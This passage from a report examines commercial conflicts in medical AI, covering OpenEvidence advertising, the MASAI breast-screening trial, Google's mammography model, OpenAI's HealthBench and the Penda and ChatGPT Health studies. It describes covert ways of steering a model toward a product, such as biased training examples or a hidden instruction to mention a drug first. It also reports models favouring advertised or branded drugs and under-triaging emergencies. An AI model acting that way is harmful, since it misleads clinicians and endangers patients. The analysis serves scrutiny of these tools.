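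Advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of supplements that lacked evidence or of drugs that were plainly worse than the alternatives. The shift occurred mainly among acceptable treatments, which makes it less dangerous but harder to detect. It could still add expense. If an advertised drug costs $500 a month and an equally good one costs $20, moving 126 of every 1,000 patients to the advertised drug adds about $60,000 a month. The researchers didn't measure costs, prescriptions or patients' health, so they couldn't say how often a changed answer would change treatment.

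The experiment doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers are biased. The researchers didn't test OpenEvidence, and they put each advertisement into the text that the models read. OpenEvidence says its answering software never receives the advertisements. If so, they can't influence the answers in the way the experiment demonstrated, but they can still influence the doctors who watch them.

The results do show why the separation matters. An outsider could check it by asking OpenEvidence the same treatment questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign and comparing how often it recommends the drug. They would also need to ask about similar drugs without campaigns, because new research could change the advice too. Omar and colleagues recommend testing models with and without promotional material, and keeping that material separate from clinical advice.

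Stenlund says Mount Sinai's hospitals work with OpenEvidence, so Mount Sinai, the researchers' employer, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risks of advertising. Public grants paid for part of the study.

Users may sometimes be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier non-medical experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. Adding a short request (about 30 tokens) for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. The exception was harmful sponsored products, which users couldn't be expected to handle themselves. A doctor could ask for a table of all suitable drugs with their benefits, side effects and prices, but someone would need to test whether this works for medical questions.

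### Steering without an advertisement

Kenneth Mandl, a physician who leads health informatics research at Boston Children's Hospital, argues in *NEJM AI* that a company can influence medical advice without visible advertising. He extends the idea of "biomarkup", in which commercial interests manipulate seemingly objective medical measures, to AI models that give advice. In his view, commercial interests could influence such a model at any stage of its development so that it favours particular products or services.

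Practice Fusion shows that drug companies will pay to influence clinical decision support. Influence over a language model could be much harder to detect. Investigators can read a rule that triggers an alert for any pain score above 4. With a language model, a developer could choose training examples that favour one drug, rank some articles above others, or add a hidden instruction to mention a certain product first. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, and no single answer from the model would reveal the pattern.

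Mandl's concern covers hospitals as well as drug companies. He finds it "easy to imagine" billing software that raises a hospital's income by nudging clinicians towards more lucrative care. The hospital would both buy the software and profit from its bias, so it would have little reason to complain. Steering could happen this way, but the argument is not evidence that it is common.

In *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2025), a digest on the Connecticut Hospital Association's website, Mandl warns that "unseen commercial forces" affect both how companies build AI tools and which ones hospitals adopt. Kanter, another expert in the article, notes that hospital committees often choose the tools, but companies don't have to report payments to committee members who are administrators rather than clinicians. Kanter suggests extending the reporting rules to these administrators and to products that don't need FDA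 authorisation.

Models can also favour a company's drug when nobody has tried to influence them. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and colleagues tested five leading models and published the results in *Nature Health*. Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that the models strongly tended to choose well-known brands over other products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they substantially raised the cost of medicines.

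The preference was associated with brand recognition and online visibility, so years of ordinary marketing may have shaped the text that the models learned from. A service that relies on medical journals could avoid some of this bias, but it would still pick up any bias in the journals' articles, many of which report trials that drug companies paid for.

### Limits on advertising and the price of free access

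An advertisement may appear beside an answer even when the answer itself is neutral. Nina Singh, a doctor, and Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argued in *JAMA* in June 2026 that advertisements in clinical decision support can change what clinicians do, especially when clinicians see many of them and the advertisements appear next to a relevant question.

Of the 271 million OpenEvidence questions studied, about 33% concerned treatment and 14% concerned diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* reports that between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own specialty, depending on the specialty. A cardiologist who asks about a skin disease knows less about the competing drugs than a dermatologist, and may be easier to persuade. These figures describe how much doctors are exposed to advertising, but the study didn't measure whether it changed their prescriptions.

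Singh and Mello want policies that would:

- keep advertisements clearly separate from clinical answers
- label advertisements openly
- strictly limit the use of specific questions to choose advertisements
- give health systems and professional organisations continuing oversight

OpenEvidence already promises separation and labels, so the limit on targeting would change its business most. When a doctor asks how to treat a patient with newly diagnosed heart failure, the company could currently show a video for a heart failure drug. Under a strict limit, it might choose advertisements only by the doctor's specialty, so she would see the same video whatever she asked about. The advertisement would then have less influence at the moment she chooses a treatment, so advertisers would probably pay less for it. This gives OpenEvidence a financial incentive to oppose the limit.

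Publishers have their own interests in this debate. EBSCO's *are physicians easy prey* discusses the recent *JAMA* criticism of advertising in clinical decision support and compares such advertising with older practices, such as placing advertisements in the middle of journal articles and drug makers' funding of continuing medical education. The comparison is useful, but EBSCO sells a subscription service that competes with OpenEvidence, so it would gain if hospitals distrusted advertising. *JAMA*'s publisher earns money by licensing its articles to OpenEvidence, but it still published Singh and Mello's criticism.

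The main argument for advertising is that it lets OpenEvidence serve every doctor for free, including those in small practices whose employers don't pay for a subscription service. Singh and Mello accept that advertising widens access, although they think subscriptions could reduce some of the risks. Wider access matters for patients because a doctor without such a service may rely on memory or on an ordinary web search, which also has advertisements.

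A subscription that replaced $400 million to $500 million in advertising revenue would cost each of about 650,000 US doctors roughly $620 to $770 a year, and more if some of them left. Running the service probably costs much less. Sacra reports a gross margin of 90%, so direct costs on annualised revenue of $300 million would be about $30 million, or less than $50 a year per doctor. This leaves out research, sales and most salaries, but it suggests that advertising also pays for growth and for the profits that investors expect. A modest subscription might keep the service running, though any fee would exclude some doctors.

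Free access also lets doctors adopt OpenEvidence without waiting for a hospital's purchasing process, and Sacra credits this for much of the service's growth. But doctors may then use it before their hospital has examined its advertising or its accuracy, which remains in dispute.

Hospitals now have an opportunity to do so. On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could connect the service to its EHR for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A hospital that accepts can negotiate terms that a single doctor can't, such as a ban on choosing advertisements based on the doctor's question. It may not bother, since it has no purchase to justify. But if the connected service can read patients' records, advertisers could benefit from far more information than a doctor types into a search box unless the hospital sets limits.

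## Breast-screening AI: a commercial product in a clinician-led trial

A company can build and sell a model while clinicians design and run the trial that tests it, as in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical makes the software used in the trial, Transpara, which searches mammograms for signs of breast cancer. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the trial, and clinicians decided how it would use Transpara.

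In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The second catches some cancers that the first misses, but breast radiologists are in short supply. Screening programmes therefore have their own interest in software that saves reading time, even if it finds no more cancers.

### One reader or two

Transpara contains two sets of neural networks, one for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and one for soft-tissue lesions. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, an earlier study by Lång and colleagues, describes how version 1.5.0 combined the networks' findings. The software scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marked those above a set level, normally 60, on the image. It then gave the whole examination a score from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious finding.

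MASAI used version 1.7.0 of the software. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also see the software's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

This rule reduced the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one woman in nine still had two readers.

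The rule is safe only if few cancers score below 10 or the single reader catches those that do. A Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, ran the same version of the software on old mammograms. Of 949 cancers that screening had found, 880 (93%) scored 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 69 would have had one reader instead of two. Of 305 cancers that radiologists hadn't found at screening, 122 also scored 10, so the software may make up for some of the lost second readings.

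*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that technical problems prevented Transpara from scoring 296 of 7,829 women's first mammograms in an Australian screening service. Five of the 296 women had cancer, so a programme that adopts the software still needs enough radiologists to read unscored mammograms twice.

### The results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

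| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer called back for tests | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false positives. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

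### Why interval cancers matter more

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round, so the woman did not benefit from her mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Lång as saying that these cancers are typically more aggressive than others.

The number of cancers found is a more ambiguous measure. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. A woman with such a tumour may have surgery and radiotherapy she doesn't need, but her cancer still counts as a successful detection in the trial's results.

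Overdiagnosis can also inflate sensitivity, which in this trial is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Without AI, this was 5.0 out of 6.76 per 1,000 women, or 74%. Suppose the software had found 1.4 more tumours per 1,000 women, all harmless, and prevented no interval cancers. Sensitivity would still have risen to 78% (6.4 out of 8.16), a rise that accounts for most of the improvement in the table. Finding harmless tumours can't reduce interval cancers, so a fall in interval cancers is better evidence that women benefit.

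MASAI's result for interval cancers is encouraging but inconclusive. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, a difference of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard.

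The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive. The three categories overlap, because one cancer can be invasive, large and aggressive, so the differences aren't separate pieces of evidence for AI.

Both the company and the university were less careful in public. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) states that Transpara "contributed to a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. Lund University's announcement had "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline and gave the 12% figure without the confidence interval.

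### Overdiagnosis, deaths and other products

Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 60 or so extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found later or never. If the AI group doesn't have fewer cancers in later screening rounds, many of the extra ones were probably harmless. Fewer cancers in later rounds wouldn't prove that the extra ones were dangerous, because ordinary screening finds harmless tumours too.

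The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The interim figures in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* were less reassuring. Of the 41 extra cancers found by then, 22 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. One expert commenting on the interim results for the UK's Science Media Centre wanted to see the grade and biological subtype of the cancers in each group. Similar patterns across the groups would have lessened the fear of overdiagnosis.

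Developers could have worked on overdiagnosis itself. An article in the New Statesman (2025) argues that the push for AI in British breast screening comes from the savings in doctors' time, and suggests that research money might be better spent on AI to identify tumours that don't need treatment. Such a model would spare some women an operation, but it wouldn't relieve a shortage of radiologists, so screening programmes have less reason to ask for it.

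The trial can't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, because two years of follow-up is too short. It also covered only one round of screening. Two of the three American radiologists in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) raised this point, and one of them, Wendie Berg, said it was unclear whether the benefits would last.

The results apply to one product in one kind of screening programme. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist with no declared conflicts, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). But Miranda noted that it tested a single AI system with one type of mammography machine, that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that it lacked data on race or ethnicity. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so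 there is no second reading to eliminate. Berg added that American hospitals get no reimbursement for the software.

### Who paid for MASAI

The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and Swedish government research funds paid for the trial. ScreenPoint isn't listed as a funder. The researchers registered the trial publicly and named interval cancers as the main outcome in their protocol, which made it hard to drop that outcome in favour of the more impressive number of cancers found.

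This arrangement removes much of the conflict seen in IBM's studies of Watson for Oncology, but it leaves interests other than payment from ScreenPoint. Lång is also a consultant at a mammography unit in Malmö that belongs to Unilabs, a private diagnostics company, and such companies could gain from software that reduces reading time. She had also studied Transpara before the trial, which gave her an academic interest in its success.

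The trial's independence also depends on the terms between the researchers and the company. For example, ScreenPoint could have supplied the software free or had a right to see the data before publication. Lund University's announcement doesn't mention who held the data or the terms for using the software.

### Google's 2020 study and its critics

Google both developed and tested a breast-screening model. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Google researchers and their partners reported that the model outperformed radiologists in some settings. Google funded the work, and the seven people who later defended it were all employees who owned company shares as part of their pay.

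That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) that outsiders couldn't reproduce the study. The model combined three neural networks, and the article left out many of the settings used to train them. For two of the three, it didn't give the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. Google had also withheld its code, saying it relied on internal tools and hardware. The critics replied that Google could have published the code anyway, with small artificial examples to show how it worked. In their view, the secrecy turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

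Google's researchers answered in the same issue and supplied the missing settings. Their other arguments were:

- Outsiders could apply to use the British mammograms, which came from a database that Google had helped to fund, and another group had already done so.
- The American mammograms weren't Google's to share.
- Much of the model used code that Google had already released, and most of the rest was of little use outside the company.
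- Releasing the trained model could lead people to use an unapproved medical device on patients, and might expose information about the patients in its training data.
- Medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture" if companies are to keep developing it.

Google's reply is convincing about the mammograms, because a company shouldn't publish patients' images without permission. Its last argument is fair too, but it describes a conflict of interest, since secrecy that protects a company's income also hides its mistakes. The critics had also made a more modest suggestion, that Google publish the model's prediction for each case beside the correct answer so that others could recheck the statistics. Google could have done this without revealing code or releasing a device, but its reply didn't address the suggestion.

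The two people who supervised the criticism also had ties to medical AI companies, one as a scientific adviser and the other as a shareholder and paid consultant. Both declared these ties in the article.

Researchers outside industry also withhold code. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) did not release its model's code or weights, to protect the model's "potential commercial viability", although the same team had made two earlier models public. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) checked health AI papers for links to code. Papers with industry authors included them slightly less often than others, but fewer than 20% of the articles from PubMed, the main index of medical research, had one.

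MASAI went some way towards showing whether a commercial product helps patients, without needing access to its code, because the trial compared what happened to women screened with and without the AI. Releasing the code for Google's model wouldn't have shown whether it helped patients, though code is more useful than a trial for finding out why a model fails.

### Google's model in London

A later study of Google's model was less favourable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) first tested an updated version on the past mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that nobody had seen at the time. The model caught 54% of these and the first human reader caught 44%, but the model would also have recalled more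 women (6.5% against 5.5%).

The researchers then ran the model at two London screening services for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 new mammograms, but its results did not affect the women's care. After about two weeks, it was recommending recall two to three times as often as the first reader, so the researchers raised its threshold for recall.

| Share of women recommended for recall | AI | First reader |
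|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, raised threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, raised threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the model's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service just met that target after the change, while the second missed it by a wide margin. In real use, not all the women the model flagged would have been called back, because a panel reviews cases in which the readers disagree, but more disagreements mean more work for the panel. In the simulation on past mammograms, using AI as the second reader increased the panel's readings by 60%, although total reading time fell by 32%.

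Kelly and colleagues had set the original threshold with mammograms from about 2016. By 2023, the services had newer machines, and the human readers had become more cautious about recalling women. The model's AUROC was 0.98 on both sets of mammograms, so a buyer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

Google deserves credit for publishing this result, since its own employees led the study. Lång says there is "a rather low bar to get started" with AI in screening, because a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems. London's experience suggests that each service, whichever product it uses, also needs to check the threshold on its own recent mammograms and keep checking it, though Transpara might be more stable than Google's model.

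Two other evaluations were more favourable, but neither randomised women. In a British study of 10,889 women, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, extra reviews prompted by an AI tool found 11 cancers that two readers had missed. The researchers estimated, partly from simulations, that the tool could cut workload by up to 31%. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar.

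A larger trial launched in England in November with £10 million and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If researchers split that many women into two equal groups and found the same rates of interval cancer as in MASAI, a 12% difference would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

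## Medical chatbots tested by their makers and by outsiders

Researchers can check a mammogram model against later diagnoses, but there is no single result to check a chatbot's medical answer against, so someone has to decide what a good answer contains. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote a widely used test of medical answers called HealthBench. The company grades the answers with one of its own models and cites the scores when it sells to hospitals. Outside researchers also test chatbots, and companies whose chatbots do badly often dispute the results.

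### How HealthBench works

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. Each ends with a message that the model under test must answer. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for every conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the formula:

score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

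A negative result counts as 0. One of their examples concerns a doctor whose patient has haemophilia. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and his blood pressure is falling. The chatbot's answer earned these points:

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor at the start to call for help | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the doctor to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
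| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, so the score is 0, even though the advice about fluids was right. The answer lost points under two criteria for the same omission. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 7 out of 25, or 0.28.

The wording of the criteria also affects scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to examine HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench for clinicians' tasks. The model flagged 30% of the criteria for combining several requirements and 65% as misaligned or rigid. If a criterion gives 10 points for stopping a drug and ordering a blood test, an answer that does only the first gets nothing, but it would get 5 if the criterion were split into two equal parts. The percentages are rough, because the number of combined criteria found depends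 strongly on which model does the flagging.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, according to The Decoder. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 graded answers and found agreement of 0.707, where 1 is perfect, compared with the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. This supports the company's figure, but average agreement can't show whether the remaining errors favour answers that read like those of OpenAI's models.

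### The scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for the model that free users of ChatGPT received in May. The model scored 51.4 out of 100 on HealthBench, 22.9 on its 1,000 hardest conversations and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians broadly agree on, it scored 94.7.

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. GPT-5.1 Instant originally scored 2.9 points more than GPT-5.3 Instant, but its answers were about 500 characters longer. After the adjustment, both models score 49.6. OpenAI deserves credit for correcting a flaw that made some of its own models look better.

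In April 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.7 for physicians (The Decoder). The same OpenAI model scored 48.1 without the clinician product, about one point above Claude.

Scores can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, and 19 days later it revised the model's HealthBench results because it had set up the test incorrectly. Outsiders know this because OpenAI recorded the correction in a public change log.

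Another company has reported a higher score than OpenAI's on the test OpenAI wrote. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct, report that the company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, scored 0.68 on the hardest conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.46. But Synduct was testing its own product on a public test, so its result involves the same kind of conflict of interest.

### What the physicians decided and what OpenAI decided

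Physicians supplied the medical judgment for HealthBench. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. The physicians say what a good answer should include and where a model goes wrong, and researchers turn this feedback into criteria.

OpenAI made most of the other decisions, including which model marks the answers, how to adjust for length and which results to publish. The hardest conversations appear in HealthBench Professional 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were deliberately trying to expose models' weaknesses. Both choices make the test harder, which is useful. If the weaknesses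 were those of OpenAI's models, these choices would also tend to lower its scores compared with its rivals'. HealthBench is still industry-driven, as Watson for Oncology was, because OpenAI controls its purpose and release.

The less obvious conflict is that OpenAI uses its physicians' feedback both to improve ChatGPT and to measure it. If these physicians like answers that end with a list of warning signs, a model trained on their feedback will learn to add one and will score higher on criteria based on their preferences. A rival trained on other doctors' feedback could give equally safe advice in a different form and score lower. This could happen even if nobody cheated and no test questions leaked into the training data.

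OpenAI also had physicians compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the model's more highly. This is good evidence that the model writes helpful replies to written questions. It provides little evidence about care that involves examining someone or noticing that a patient has left something out.

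### AI Consult in Nairobi

OpenAI has also helped to study one of its models with real patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green tick means that the model found no problem, a yellow bell means that it has advice, and a red alert means that the clinician must read its response before continuing. Penda's clinical team decided what AI Consult should check and when it should interrupt, so the tool is clinician-led even though it runs on a company's model.

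Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

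The AI did not clearly improve patients' health. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Some of the fall in errors may reflect better notes. The raters saw only what clinicians had typed, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details. If a clinician without the tool took a child's temperature but forgot to record it, a rater could count an error that never happened. The largest fall, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination, where fuller notes would make the most difference.

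From March, Penda also coached the clinicians in the AI group, telling each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and recognising those who used the tool well. The figures of 16% and 13% cover this period. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues discuss this openly and argue that a good model isn't enough without such support.

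OpenAI paid for the study, employs seven of its 18 authors, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the 108 physicians who rated the notes. The physicians didn't know which visits involved AI, so they couldn't easily have favoured it. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes. Treatment errors were 12.7% lower with AI by the physicians' ratings and 21.5% lower by GPT-4.1's. The researchers used the physicians' smaller figure as their main result.

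OpenAI cited the Penda results and HealthBench when it launched its products for hospitals in January 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Its claim that the tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors matches the study, but a hospital buyer would also need to know that the study found no measurable change in patients' recovery.

### The later randomised trial

A second study at Penda measured patients' outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

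The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

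The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups saw different mixes of patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If failures are more common at that clinic, the raw figures make AI Consult look worse than it is. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

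The notes did improve. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the tool had little effect on patients.

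The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. Both used GPT-4o at the same clinic network, and both found better notes but no clear change in patients' health. OpenAI's involvement in the first seems to have mattered less than the choice of which result to emphasise. But the trial wasn't fully separate from Penda, because Korom and Kiptinness co-wrote both papers and hold stock options in Penda.

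Universities also choose flattering headlines. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, leaves out the main outcome, which appears in the line below. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Such cases may be genuine but too rare for a trial of this size to detect.

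### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of the service. They wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians used medical societies' guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers tested 16 versions of each scenario, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to insurance, for a total of 960 conversations, according to TechBriefly (2026).

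ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it was tested on. It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor (Digital Health Insights, 2026). It did well on obvious emergencies such as strokes, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours (Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*). In one case, it correctly described the signs of early respiratory failure but still advised the patient to wait.

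OpenAI had said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). This is a weak defence, because telling someone to go to hospital is neither diagnosis nor treatment, and OpenAI's own HealthBench awards points for it. In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when people may need urgent care. It based this claim on its own evaluations and didn't mention the Mount Sinai test in the announcement.

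The Mount Sinai test measures something different from HealthBench Consensus, on which GPT-5.2 Instant, an OpenAI model from about the same time, scored 94.9. That difference could explain the whole gap between the results, even if both testers were perfectly fair. Suppose a test has 100 conversations, 10 of which involve subtle emergencies, and a model mishandles 5 of those and nothing else. It would score 95% overall while failing half the emergencies.

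The 52% is also less precise than readers might expect from 960 conversations, because only some of the 60 scenarios were emergencies and each appeared 16 times with small changes. A newer model may do better, but outsiders would need to run the same scenarios on the current version of ChatGPT Health to find out. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, doesn't want people to give up on such tools and says "the need for these tools is real" where care is hard to get.

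### Three tests of doctors' chatbots

Disputes over testing became public in summer 2026, when three groups of researchers compared general chatbots with products made for doctors, as Palmer (2026) describes in the STAT report *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* The products for doctors included OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, and the assistant sold by Doximity, a professional network for physicians.

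| Researchers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone Health | 500 multiple-choice, 500 from HealthBench, 100 from NYU doctors | General models did better on all three sets |
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | About 620 from OpenEvidence users | OpenEvidence did better than three general models |
| ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford | Over 1,000 based on real requests to specialists | Severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for doctors' products and 8.9% to 24.6% for general models |

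OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an "obvious conflict of interest" because NYU doctors were developing their own medical model. It also asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper, according to the consultancy Darwin Research. Its main scientific objection was that the multiple-choice and HealthBench questions are public, so a general model may have learned the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, says his company chose not to train on these questions.

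The objection is fair for those two sets, but it can't explain the result on the third, NYU's 100 questions from doctors. Those questions had never been public, and the general models still did better. OpenEvidence replied that the researchers hadn't explained how they selected the questions, and Spichak (2026) notes that the researchers released only a sample. The result is therefore hard to check, but that doesn't show the selection was unfair.

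Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, raised a different objection, that language models marking HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance". That could favour OpenAI's models, but models from Google and Anthropic also beat the doctors' products in NYU's tests. All three companies' models may share a chatbot style that the marker scores highly, so the objection could still explain part of the HealthBench result, though it can't explain the multiple-choice scores.

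Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked the UCSF group to run another comparison. The group posted its results less than two weeks later in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI* (2026). The physicians who graded the answers preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, source quality and three other measures. The group had fixed its statistical plan in advance and released the questions as a public test. But OpenEvidence chose and supplied the questions and decided when the study began, and its advertising income depends on doctors' trust.

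Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Eric Oermann, the NYU paper's senior author, says NYU's doctors asked short questions, while OpenEvidence's users asked far longer ones. A product may be better suited to questions from the people who already choose it. The studies also used different graders and model versions, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a comparison by the vendor iatroX.

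ARISE's test, NOHARM, measured whether advice could harm patients. Most of the severe errors were omissions of something important. ARISE tested four products for doctors through direct connections, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported that Doximity "came out on top", and Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence advertised another part of the study, in which doctors could pick any tool and chose OpenEvidence most often. The two companies are also suing each other, so each has a strong reason to present small differences as victories.

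### Who can run a test

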